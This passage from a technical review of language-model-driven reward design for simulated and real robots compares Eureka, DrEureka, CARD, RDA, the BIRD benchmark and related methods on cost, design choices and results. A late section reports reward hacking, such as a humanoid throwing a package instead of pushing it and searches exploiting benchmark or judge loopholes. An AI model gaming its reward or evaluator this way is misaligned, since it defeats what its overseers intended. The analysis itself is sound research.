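Ma and colleagues used the PPO settings that came with each task, which the developers had tuned for their own rewards. These settings favoured the experts and could have put Eureka at a serious disadvantage, since Booth and colleagues found that changing just the discount factor can completely reorder a ranking of rewards.

The choice of checkpoint is a smaller issue. For every method, the researchers saved the policy at ten points during training and reported the best score among them. If one policy's success rate swings between 50% and 80% while another's stays at 70%, the first gets the higher score even though its average is lower. On the Dexterity tasks, Eureka's learning curves were less smooth than those of the expert rewards, so this rule may have slightly favored Eureka.

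Above all, the search needs a benchmark score that measures what people want. For a goal such as running with a stable gait, such a score may not exist, and a policy can score well while moving in ways nobody asked for. Reflection would not reveal this because, as *RDA* (2026) points out, it consists only of statistics and includes no view of the behaviour. All these results date from 2023, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has since re-examined Eureka and its design choices in matched tests with newer models.

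### Revising with human feedback

A person can take over parts of the loop. The simplest way is to use a human-written reward as the first program and let Eureka improve it. On the Dexterity tasks where Ma and colleagues tried this, the result was better than both the human reward and Eureka's usual result, whether the human reward was good or bad. They suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. This fits the mistakes Booth and colleagues saw in their grid-world sessions.

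A person's comments can also replace the benchmark score. GPT-4 then writes one program per round and revises it in response to the comments, as in Text2Reward. The researchers used this method to teach the humanoid to run. The first policy moved in forward squat jumps. After a comment, GPT-4 added terms for alternating legs and an upright torso, and the humanoid walked like a duck, with its torso very low. The next policy hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then added a penalty for using the legs unequally but dropped its earlier penalty for a low torso, and in the fourth comment the person asked GPT-4 to restore it.

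To test the result, the researchers showed 20 students not involved in the work two videos in random order, one of this humanoid and one of the humanoid from the ordinary search. Fifteen preferred the version with human feedback, although it ran more slowly (5.58 against 7.53 on the benchmark's measure of speed). If people had no preference, that version would get 15 or more votes only about 2% of the time. Still, everyone compared the same two policies, so the test supports this one gait more than the method in general.

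### From simulation to real robots

A policy that scores well in simulation may fail on a real robot. The simulator only approximates real physics, and a search for high scores tends to favour rewards without safety terms, because straining the motors can make a simulated robot faster. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends Eureka into a three-stage system that addresses both problems.

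It begins with an ordinary Eureka search whose task description includes safety instructions. For a four-legged robot that should run at 2 metres per second, the prompt also asks for smooth leg movements, a steady torso at a height of 0.34 metres, and joints that stay away from their limits. The researchers wanted GPT-4 to balance all the terms together, because penalties added by hand to a finished reward can be too large and make a robot overly cautious.

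The next stage prepares for domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies physical properties such as friction and mass during training so that the policy learns to cope with variation. If the ranges of these properties are too narrow, the policy won't be robust, and if they are too wide, it may not learn the task. DrEureka takes the policy from the first stage, changes one property at a time, and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still performs well. This requires no further training, but it doesn't test combinations, so a policy that copes with low friction and with a heavy load separately may still fail when it meets both.

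Finally, GPT-4 receives these limits, picks the properties to vary and chooses a range for each. For the running robot, it used only the lower half of the permitted bounciness range, explaining that the task did not involve bouncing. GPT-4 writes 16 such configurations, and a new policy trains on each.

The researchers tested the policies on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, on a five-metre track. The table separates the effect of the reward from that of the randomised physics.

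| Reward | Physics during training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-chosen ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka without safety prompt | Fixed | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eureka with safety prompt | Fixed | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Eureka with safety prompt | Human-chosen ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| Eureka with safety prompt | Full tested ranges | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Eureka with safety prompt | Random choice within tested ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
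| Eureka with safety prompt | GPT-4's choice, no tested ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Eureka with safety prompt | GPT-4's choice within tested ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Eureka with safety prompt | GPT-4's choice within tested ranges, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The safety prompt produced the largest gain. The robot did not walk without it, but nearly matched the human design once it was added, even with fixed physics. GPT-4's choice of ranges added about 0.45 metres per second on average, but only when GPT-4 knew the tested limits. When it had to guess them, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily and dangerously that many immediately triggered the robot's power cut-off. Two older methods that adjust the ranges through repeated trials on the real robot reached 1.46 and 1.28 metres per second when they started from the same limits.

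The comparison with the human design is less well controlled, because the human-written setup trained the robot for a range of speeds, whereas DrEureka's policies were trained only for the test speed of 2 metres per second.

On a second task, a robotic hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube without seeing it. The human design turned it by 3.24 radians, about half a turn. DrEureka's best policy turned it by 9.39 radians, and its average policy by 4.67. The paper's introduction describes the best result as nearly 300% more rotations, but it is 2.9 times as many, or 190% more. DrEureka's average policy dropped the cube after 16 seconds, while the human design held it for the full 20.

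The researchers had the four-legged robot balance on a yoga ball, a task without any existing design. The simulator could model the ball only as a rigid object, so they told GPT-4 in the prompt that the real ball was soft and bouncy. In the laboratory, with a loose strap to keep it from falling, the robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average. Outdoors, with a limit on its speed, it kept going for more than four minutes over grass and pavements, even when someone kicked the ball.

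People put a good deal of knowledge into DrEureka's prompts, although Ma and colleagues describe it as working without human supervision. The prompt for the running robot includes the torso height, and the one for the yoga ball recommends a weight of about 0.00001 for penalties on motor torque, because the raw torque values are large. People also have to pick the final policy. Each of the 16 policies trains under different simulated physics, so their scores in simulation aren't comparable, and people have to try them on the robot to find the best one.

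## Which search refinements help, and what a search costs

A search like Eureka's calls a language model and trains a policy for every candidate reward. Training usually takes far more compute than the call, so many refinements try to train fewer policies, shorten the training or get more out of each run. Nearly all the refinements improved results in the papers that introduced them, but few of the gains held up when researchers compared the refinements under equal conditions.

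### What a search spends

Ma and colleagues ran each Eureka search of 80 programs in less than a day on eight A100 GPUs, which is at most 192 GPU-hours. Each training run uses up to 8 GB of GPU memory, so they estimate that four older V100 GPUs would also be enough.

BIRD, the benchmark introduced in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, uses smaller searches. In each of five rounds, the model writes eight rewards, and a policy trains on each, usually for 1 million environment steps. That makes 40 reward-writing calls for 40 million steps, or one per million. The last two columns below show the published totals divided by the number of searches and policies.

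| Group of tasks | Hardware per training run | Searches | Total hours | Hours per search | Minutes per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm at a table) | 8 virtual CPUs | 800 | 4,200 | 5.3 | 8 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 8 virtual CPUs | 400 | 1,400 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Assistax (robot that assists a patient) | 1 H200 GPU | 214 | 1,600 | 7.5 | 11 |
| HumanoidBench (human-shaped robot) | 1 H200 GPU | 93 | 2,200 | 24 | 35 |

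Policies in Assistax train for 20 million steps, but a fast simulator keeps the time short.

The roughly 1,500 searches also made about 200,000 model calls and used 2.2 billion tokens, the word fragments model providers use to measure text. That averages about 130 calls and 1.5 million tokens per search. Only about 40 calls per search were needed to write the rewards. Many of the others were used to judge recordings of policies and rate code.

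*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model costs less than $0.14 per task and that policy training typically costs several orders of magnitude more. This is plausible for GPU training. If a search takes 100 GPU-hours at an assumed $1 each, training costs about 700 times as much as the language model.

Querying the language model can cost more than training when training is cheap and the model is expensive. If tokens cost $5 per million, eight virtual CPUs $0.40 per hour and an H200 $3 per hour, an average BIRD search would use about $7 worth of tokens, compared with $2 of computing on Meta-World and $71 on HumanoidBench. Training takes most of the time on both benchmarks.

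### Rejecting rewards before training

The most direct saving is to recognise a bad reward without training on it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, built a system called CARD that does this with recordings from earlier runs:

1. GPT-4 writes one reward program. If it crashes, CARD discards it and requests another.
2. A policy trains on the reward, and CARD stores rollouts that succeeded and rollouts that failed.
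3. GPT-4 receives the training statistics and details of the rollouts with the highest and lowest returns, then revises the program.
4. CARD applies the revised reward to the stored rollouts and checks how often a success earns more per step than a failure.
5. If the share is above 80%, a new policy trains. Otherwise, GPT-4 sees the share and two example rollouts and revises the program again without any training.

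With two revisions, CARD trains at most three policies. Sun and colleagues report that it matched or beat the other automated methods on all 12 manipulation tasks, and expert rewards on 10. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. The Eureka figure is based on 96 calls, but with the usual 80 it would still use about 39 times as many tokens as CARD. A third revision helped on some harder tasks but made results considerably worse on two others.

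CARD's check compares rewards per step because successful episodes often end early, and a long failure could otherwise collect more in total. But the training algorithm maximises the total. Under the earlier cube reward, an arm that finishes at step 150 collects up to 400, while one that dangles the cube for 500 steps collects close to 1,000. Per step, the success earns 2.7 and the failure 2.0, so CARD would approve a reward that teaches the arm to dangle the cube. The failure still collects more in total when rewards are discounted at 0.99.

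Such a check also saves nothing if every reward passes. While developing its own method, BIRD tested whether each candidate reward gave more to an expert's rollouts than to random behaviour. This test is easier to pass than CARD's, and it rejected none of roughly 600 candidates.

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) evaluates rewards for steering a robot through a crowd with three tests, each requiring more computation than the last. The first test uses stored recordings. For each moment in a recorded scene, a fixed rule ranks several possible trajectories, placing success above progress and progress above collision. The candidate reward ranks the same trajectories, and its score is the average rank correlation between the two orders. With three trajectories, for example, swapping the top two gives a correlation of 0.5. Scoring a generation of rewards takes minutes on a CPU.

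The rewards that evolve under this test then go through rounds of short training with small policies, and the language model edits them based on the results. Only the final few rounds use full training. In crowds with randomised behaviour, the robot reached its goal in 93.2% of trials, compared with 91.4% for CARD, 86.7% for Eureka and 89.4% for CrowdNav++, an existing system with a hand-designed reward. However, it intruded on people's space more often than CrowdNav++ (7.7 against 4.2 on a measure where lower is better). The first-stage rule for ranking trajectories covers success, progress and collisions, but not these intrusions.

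### Getting more from each training run

Other methods still train on many rewards but reuse what earlier runs produced. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes several of them.

ROSKA (2025) gives each new policy a warm start by initializing it with a mixture of the best previous policy and random values. Short trial runs determine the proportions. An arm that can already grasp the cube therefore does not have to relearn grasping when the reward for lifting changes.

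LaRes (2025) trains several agents at once, each with its own reward, and stores their environment steps in a shared memory that all of them learn from. A recorded step contains a state, an action and the next state, which remain valid under any reward. Only the reward has to be recalculated, and this takes little compute because the reward is code. If eight agents simulate 1 million steps in total, each can therefore train on all 1 million. This reduces the simulation needed, but each agent still has to learn from the examples. From time to time, the language model rewrites the weaker rewards based on the best one.

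R* (2025) adjusts the numbers in a reward without training a policy. The language model writes small critic programs that judge which of two recorded segments is better. R* then fits the reward's parameters to these judgements, using the formula

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

where R_A and R_B are the rewards for the two segments. In the earlier cube program, a `W_LIFT` of 1 gave 0.9 per step for hovering and 0.8 for holding the cube at the marker. For segments of one step, the formula gives holding only a 47% chance of being better. If a critic prefers holding, the fit raises `W_LIFT`, and at a value of 10 the chance is 85%. The adjustment is only as good as the critics, which come from a language model too. R* also creates a quarter of each batch by copying a component from one reward into another, which needs no model call.

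Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MLREF* that methods like Eureka lose useful parts of a reward when the language model rewrites the whole program. Their system stores each part as a named module in a pool and builds rewards as weighted sums of modules. In each round, the language model proposes three revised pools by adding, deleting, modifying or rewriting modules, and the system trains a policy on a reward from each pool. It discards any pool whose policy scores too far below the best result so far and merges the rest. If no pool is good enough, it returns to the previous one and gives the model feedback on what failed.

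The weights combine the model's own judgement with a measure of how closely a module's reward followed the policy's performance during training, allowing for a delay. This measure can be misleading, because a module that rewards only success will follow performance closely but offer little guidance to an agent that hasn't succeeded yet.

Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent, which searches a tree of rewards, on about the same budget. MLREF trained on 81 candidate rewards (three runs of nine rounds, with three candidates per round) and the others on 80. MLREF's average was 25.2% above the best competitor's on seven tasks labelled as locomotion and 6.6% above it on ten manipulation tasks, but it came first on only four of the seven and two of the ten. Its largest gains included opening a cabinet drawer (0.997 against 0.701) and lifting a pot with two hands (0.930 against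 0.569). On a task that turns an object in a robotic hand, it scored 11.8 against Eureka's 17.1, and its scores varied widely between training runs.

Removing the pool lowered MLREF's performance to 73% of the full system's across three tasks, though it made no difference on one of them. Removing the step where the model analyses the last round lowered it to 53%. These percentages depend heavily on a block-stacking task where the full system scored only 0.313, with a standard deviation of 0.244.

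### Keeping several rewards in play

Eureka builds each batch on a single reward, so one bad choice can misdirect the whole search. REvolve (2025) keeps separate populations of rewards, called islands. The language model modifies one reward or combines two from the same island, and the result joins the island only if it scores at least the island's average. REvolve was designed for tasks such as driving, where people compare videos of the trained policies, but it can also use a benchmark score.

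RF-Agent (2025) arranges rewards in a tree, with each revision branching from the reward it changed. To choose which branch to extend, it uses a standard rule from game-playing programs that balances high-scoring branches against those with few attempts. LIMEN (2026) searches for the agent's observations as well as its reward, on the grounds that a good reward cannot help an agent that lacks the information it needs.

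Chang and colleagues keep the five best rewards and build on them with three prompts. The first is for unusual ideas, the second for cautious corrections to the best reward, and the third for combining two rewards. Early rounds mostly use the first prompt, and later rounds the other two. On six tasks, with scores scaled so that an expert reward gets 1.0, their system averaged 2.49, compared with 2.15 for RF-Agent, 1.85 for REvolve and 1.46 for Eureka.

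Each new system outscored the older ones in its own paper, but the papers report conflicting comparisons among the older systems. On the task of turning an object in the hand, RF-Agent scored 8.0 to Eureka's 4.9 in R2E, but 16.5 to Eureka's 17.1 in MLREF. On a quadcopter task where scores closer to zero are better, RF-Agent scored −0.027 to Eureka's −0.042 in R2E, but −0.277 to Eureka's −0.042 in MLREF. The two papers used different language models, which may explain some of the difference. These results don't establish whether tree search is an improvement.

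### Six methods under equal conditions

Researchers built BIRD to settle such questions. It implements 14 methods as settings of one program, so methods that make the same choice run the same code. They compared six of the methods: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and RDA, which relies on a vision-language model's judgement instead of a benchmark score. Ten of the 21 tasks came from Meta-World, five from Gym MuJoCo, four from Assistax and two from HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and all methods used the same training algorithm within each group of tasks. The researchers repeated each search five or ten times.

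REvolve did best on every group except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. Additional rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most revisions only changed the weights of existing terms.

Every method except CARD trained 40 policies per search. In their original designs, Eureka trains 80, RF-Agent 88 and REvolve 112, while RDA trains only 20. REvolve also used three islands instead of 13, because eight candidates per round would have left most islands with a single member. The results therefore show which methods work best on a small budget, and a tree search might benefit more than the other methods from a larger one.

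Refining the search may help less when the training algorithm is stronger. On Meta-World and Gym MuJoCo, the researchers chose a modest algorithm, PPO with default settings, because a stronger one solves several of the Meta-World tasks with almost any reasonable reward.

CARD trained four policies and used about a tenth as many environment steps as the others. It ran only on Meta-World and Gym MuJoCo, where it did worse than the others, but by less than the researchers expected from the difference in budget. This contradicts Sun and colleagues' finding that CARD was at least as good as Eureka, though the models and many of the tasks were different. The smaller-than-expected gap suggests that most of the benefit of a search comes from its first few trainings. CARD may still be better value for anyone paying for the training.

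### Thirty design choices

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. They used nine tasks with five repetitions each, and divided the change in benchmark score by the normal variation on that task. Only four choices clearly helped:

- **Best checkpoint by the policy's own reward.** The search evaluates the version of the policy that earned the most under the candidate reward, instead of the last version. This requires no benchmark score and protects against a policy that gets worse late in training.
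- **Summarised feedback.** The language model receives a summary of the evaluation.
- **Task success as the score.** The search ranks candidates by whether their policies complete the task.
- **A history of four turns.** The prompt contains several earlier exchanges instead of only the latest one.

Even this short list may include a result that is due to chance. If none of the 30 choices had any effect, we would still expect about one to look helpful based on its 95% interval.

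Several choices that the original papers present as important had no clear benefit in BIRD. Eureka did worse without the statistics on each reward component, but neither these statistics nor numerical reflection clearly helped in BIRD. Warm starts, which are central to ROSKA, also made no clear difference, though BIRD tested a simpler version that copies the best policy without mixing in random values. The environment's source code, tips on reward design and a written explanation of each reward's purpose had no clear benefit either.

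Adding two islands to other methods did not clearly help. This is the most surprising result, because islands are the main feature of REvolve, the best of the six methods. REvolve's advantage may come from something else, such as its archive of earlier rewards, or islands may help only when combined with its other features.

Choices without a clear benefit may still help, since a test on nine tasks could easily miss a modest effect. Some choices helped on certain tasks and hurt on others. But the results show that a component's success in one system is weak evidence that it will improve another.

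### A better method from simple parts

The researchers next asked whether a few simple choices could add up to a better method. They started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four difficult Meta-World tasks, usually changing one thing at a time. The final version, ERA-U, raised the success rate by 0.21 over RDA, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.32. It makes five additions:

- The language model describes the idea behind a reward before writing the code.
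- The search uses the checkpoint that earned the most under the policy's own reward.
- The vision-language model gives a continuous score.
- It sees the simulator's state as well as the images.
- A new reward replaces the current best only if it beats it.

A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the benchmark's own reward instead of the vision-language model's score. The researchers did not tune it further.

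Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. The order stayed the same without the tasks used during development, so the gains don't come only from fitting those tasks. ERA-S was clearly better than REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly better than RDA. Excluding one task that every method solved, ERA-S had the highest average on nine tasks, ERA-U on three, and older methods on seven, while ERA-S and ERA-U tied on one.

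It is harder to say which addition caused the improvement. Writing down the idea first gave a gain of 0.13 in a configuration that also used expert demonstrations to check rewards, but only 0.01 without the demonstrations. The check had never rejected a reward, but the demonstrations may have helped in another way, because the system also showed them to the language model and the judge. The drop may also be chance, since the intervals overlap widely. The final step added the checkpoint rule, but it also switched off early stopping and roughly tripled the number of environment steps. The comparison with RDA is still fair, because both trained 40 policies.

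### More candidates or more rounds

A fixed number of training runs can be done in one large batch or many small ones. A large batch can run in parallel, while several rounds let the language model use earlier results to revise its reward functions. Ma and colleagues compared two rounds with one larger batch and called revision indispensable.

BIRD tested different ways of dividing 16 candidates into rounds, using Eureka on ten Meta-World tasks. The divisions ranged from 16 rounds of one candidate to a single round of 16. The choice made no visible difference on seven tasks, but the single round did worst on the other three, which were opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object.

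Writing all 80 candidate rewards in a single round, without feedback, did at least as well as Eureka's usual five rounds of 16. Success was 0.01 higher on average with the single round, with an interval from about 0 to 0.02 for the difference. Starting with large batches and shrinking them, or starting small and growing them, also changed little.

Chang and colleagues got a different result with their own system. On all three tasks they tested, both more rounds and more candidates per round improved the score. The success rate for taking the cap off a pen shows the pattern:

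| Rounds | Candidates per round | Total candidates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 16 | 112 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 24 | 120 | 0.95 |

Five rounds of eight candidates did better than three rounds of 16 while using fewer training runs, and this was also true on the other two tasks. Part of the advantage may be specific to this system, which uses its specialised prompts only from the second round.

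Task difficulty may explain why the two studies differ. Most of BIRD's Meta-World tasks are easy enough that one of the first few rewards already works, so feedback can add little. The pen task starts at 39%, which leaves more room for improvement. A practical approach would be to start with one moderate batch of rewards and run further rounds only if none of the resulting policies performs well enough.

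### Better policies without the experts' reward

One might expect a search to improve because its rewards become more like the expert's. BIRD tested this with EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions. EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a set of environment steps and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

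The researchers measured the distance between the best reward of each round and the benchmark's own reward, using steps from rollouts of a competent policy. The distance is 0 for identical rewards and about 0.7 for unrelated ones.

On Meta-World, the rewards of Eureka, RDA and CARD started at a distance of about 0.2 (a correlation of 0.92), compared with 0.65 for random rewards. With further rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of the 40 combinations of four methods and ten tasks, and rose in ten. On Gym MuJoCo, only CARD's rewards moved closer. Distance was almost uncorrelated with benchmark score, at −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on Gym MuJoCo.

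The model thus seems to get the general shape of the reward right on its first attempt. Later gains come from changes that suit the training algorithm, or from trying more candidates until one happens to be better. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the most useful reward can differ from the measure of success.

The short distances can be consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts'. Ma and colleagues compared the raw rewards, with any shaping included, over every step of a training run, including the early ones, when the policy was still clumsy. Two rewards can score those early steps differently and still score a competent policy's behavior similarly. The tasks and language models also differed.

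### The choice of language model

Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward in BIRD, so the benchmark can't show whether a refinement matters more with a weaker model. Chang and colleagues tested three models with both Eureka and their own system. The tasks were to make a four-legged robot run fast and to turn an object in a robotic hand.

| Task | Language model | Eureka | R2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 3.9 | 6.2 |
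| Running | Qwen3-Max | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Running | GPT-5.4 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| Turning an object | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Turning an object | Qwen3-Max | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Turning an object | GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 9.6 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that their method, R2E, benefits more than Eureka from a stronger model. The table supports this only for the change from Qwen3-Coder-Flash to Qwen3-Max on the second task. On the running task, R2E helped the weakest model most. With GPT-5.4, its lead on the second task shrank from 4.0 to 1.7. In several of these comparisons, changing the model made a larger difference than changing the search method. In Liu and colleagues' tests, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o hurt performance more than removing any part of MLREF.

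Some of the refinements that made no clear difference in BIRD might therefore have helped GPT-4, for which Ma and colleagues designed Eureka. The tasks may also have been in Claude Opus 5's training data, since the benchmarks are public. All the tasks involve simulated robots, so the results may not apply to games or other areas. BIRD did not study how to make a search cheaper, so it doesn't show which method gives the best policy for a given amount of money. That would require comparing the methods at several budgets, including CARD with 40 trainings and the others with four.

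## Judging whether the trained behaviour is what was asked for

In HumanoidBench's package delivery task, a human-shaped robot should walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target without losing contact. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy trained on a reward found by Eureka succeeded in 95% of test episodes, but the robot threw the package instead of pushing it. The benchmark checks only whether the package ends up within 0.1 metres of the target, so a search that selects rewards by success rate cannot distinguish throwing from pushing.

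Reward hacking can also occur at the level of the search. Each policy maximises its reward code, and the search then maximises the benchmark score over the trained policies. If the reward code contains a loophole, such as a bonus for every step forward, the policy usually scores badly on the benchmark and the search drops that reward. But the search favours rewards that lead policies to exploit a loophole in the benchmark score itself. This becomes more likely with more candidates. If 1 in 20 candidate rewards produces a policy that gets a top score by exploiting the benchmark, a batch of eight will include at least one such policy 34% of the time, and a search of 40 will include one 87% of the time.

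*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls a search supervised if it uses the benchmark score, as Eureka does, and unsupervised if it doesn't. An unsupervised search needs another judge, such as a vision-language model (VLM), a person, or metrics that the language model writes. Such a judge could detect that the robot threw the package, and it also allows goals that nobody has turned into a formula, such as good sportsmanship in a race. But the search can exploit the judge's mistakes instead.

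### The Reward Design Agent

Lee and colleagues built the Reward Design Agent (RDA) around a VLM that looks at what each policy does. A search runs for five rounds:

1. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the environment code and an image, and splits the task into roughly five to ten subtasks. It does this once, at the start.
2. It writes four or eight reward programs. Each is a weighted sum of terms for the subtasks, plus a one-time bonus for success.
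3. A policy trains on each program, sometimes starting from the best policy of the previous round.
4. RDA records three rollouts per policy. GPT-5 receives 20 frames and the values of the reward terms, and gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 with a reason.
5. RDA averages the scores, summarises the recurring failures and keeps the reward with the highest average.
6. GPT-5 rewords a subtask if its wording contributed to the problem, then revises the reward code.

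In one round of the package task, the robot crouched, leaned its torso against the box and pushed it along. GPT-5 gave 0.5 for the subtask of placing both hands on the back of the box, because the reward for hand contact was weak. It reworded the subtask to require both palms and changed the code. In simplified form, the main change was:

```python
bilateral_contact = min(left_contact, right_contact)
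reward_box_forward = forward_motion * bilateral_contact
reward_progress = progress * bilateral_contact
```

If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right hand 0.1, the average is 0.5 but the minimum is 0.1. With the minimum, the robot gets only a tenth of the reward for moving the box. Over the search, a separate model's rating of how well the robot followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. The success rate reached 100% early, so it could not have guided the later improvements.

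RDA does not rank rewards by the benchmark score, but GPT-5 still receives some information about it. The success bonus uses the benchmark's own test for success, and the bonus's value appears in the data given to GPT-5. In the rollout above, GPT-5 noted that the bonus had never triggered.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four HumanoidBench tasks, using the same language model and training budget for both. They measured success with the benchmarks' own tests. To measure alignment, they had GPT-4.1 rate videos of the policies from 1 to 5 on how well each policy followed the instruction, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

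| Task | RDA alignment | Eureka alignment | RDA success | Eureka success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, average of 12 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| HumanoidBench, average of 4 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Deliver the package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Go through a door | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shoot a basketball | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

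The benchmarks' hand-written dense rewards did worse than both systems, with an average alignment of 0.68 on ManiSkill and 0.16 on HumanoidBench. RDA was also the only method that ever plugged in a charger, the hardest of the tabletop tasks.

The basketball result is a reason to be cautious about the alignment scores. RDA's policies never got the ball into the basket. The researchers say that rewarding the robot for catching the ball discouraged it from throwing it. GPT-4.1 still gave these policies full marks, although its instructions reserved the top rating for videos that achieve every goal. Excluding basketball reduces RDA's lead in alignment on HumanoidBench from 0.23 to 0.14.

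The researchers chose GPT-4.1 as the grader so that GPT-5 would not grade its own work. But both models judge from video frames, so they may miss the same things, and a search that selects whatever one VLM rates highly may produce results that another rates highly for the wrong reasons. No people rated the policies. The thrown package is convincing because anyone can see the difference, but the exact alignment scores are less trustworthy.

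An ablation on the charger and package tasks suggests that visual analysis of the rollouts matters most for alignment. Eureka had an alignment of 0.31, and starting from earlier policies raised it only to 0.35. Adding visual analysis raised it to 0.82, and adding subtasks raised it to 0.84. The researchers also credit subtasks with raising success from 83% to 100%. In their main results, however, the full system succeeded 67% of the time with the charger and 100% with the package, an average of about 83%, which is the same as the ablation's result without subtasks.

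Increasing the number of candidates per round from one to eight also raised alignment from 0.46 to 0.84 and success from 0.20 to 1.00. Each search took about 20 to 40 GPU-hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task.

### Choosing between racing drivers

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, wanted an agent that wins races in the video game Gran Turismo 7 while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. (This is Michel Ma, not the Ma who led Eureka.) Their baseline was GT Sophy, an agent that was trained with an expert-designed reward and has beaten top human players.

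In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions from a list of the game's variables, and a filter keeps five. A full training run takes about ten days on one A100 GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so the candidates train for only a fifth as long. For each of the ten pairs of agents, a vision-language model describes clips of both, and a language model picks the better one using the descriptions and driving data.

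A Bradley–Terry model ranks the agents by using these choices to estimate a strength for each one, with the same formula that R* applies to rewards. Since every pair meets exactly once, the ranking is the same as counting wins. A person watches only the top-ranked agent and comments on its driving, and GPT-4o uses the comments to write the next ten rewards.

The filter relies on the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well a reward agrees with earlier choices between pairs of rollouts:

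(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

A reward that agrees with eight choices out of ten gets a coefficient of 0.6. In theory, filtering by this coefficient removes bad rewards without training on them. In a later test, though, the coefficient needed about 100 choices to predict the winning agents clearly better than chance. The search had collected at most 30 choices when it last used the filter, so Ma and colleagues conclude that the filter probably contributed little.

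To evaluate the final agents, the researchers ran races in which the agent started last behind 19 built-in opponents. They disqualified agents that spent more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They ran ten searches with each of three versions:

| Version | Agents within the limits | Agents better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
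| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five trained rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Comments from a person helped agents stay within the limits more than choosing among several candidates did. That person was one of the researchers, and comments from someone less expert might help less. The system also produced cars that race in reverse or drift as much as possible, with a single search for each behaviour. No score existed for these results, so people judged them by watching.

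### Metrics written by the model

A program can also judge the trained behaviour. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) introduces LEARN-Opt, which receives only a written description of the system and the goal. In each round, a language model writes eight reward programs, and LEARN-Opt trains a policy on each. It stores the states and actions from test runs in a table.

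The model then reasons about what good behaviour would look like in this table, proposes a metric, and writes code to calculate it and rank the policies. It does this three times, and the three programs vote on the best reward. The system reuses these programs in all five rounds, so judging a policy needs no further model calls. In a separate test, the votes agreed more often with human-defined metrics as the number of programs rose to three, but adding more helped little.

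The table compares ten searches per method using GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model. The scores come from training with the rewards on four new random seeds. "Original" is the reward that comes with the simulator.

| Task and measure | Original | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
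| Hover a quadcopter, distance (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged running, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid running, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Open a cabinet, share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The average LEARN-Opt search and the average Eureka search both did worse than the original reward on every task. The best of ten LEARN-Opt searches beat the original on four tasks, so Cardenoso and Caarls recommend running several searches. But they identified the best search using the human-defined metrics that LEARN-Opt is supposed to make unnecessary, and someone without such a metric would still have to choose among the ten results.

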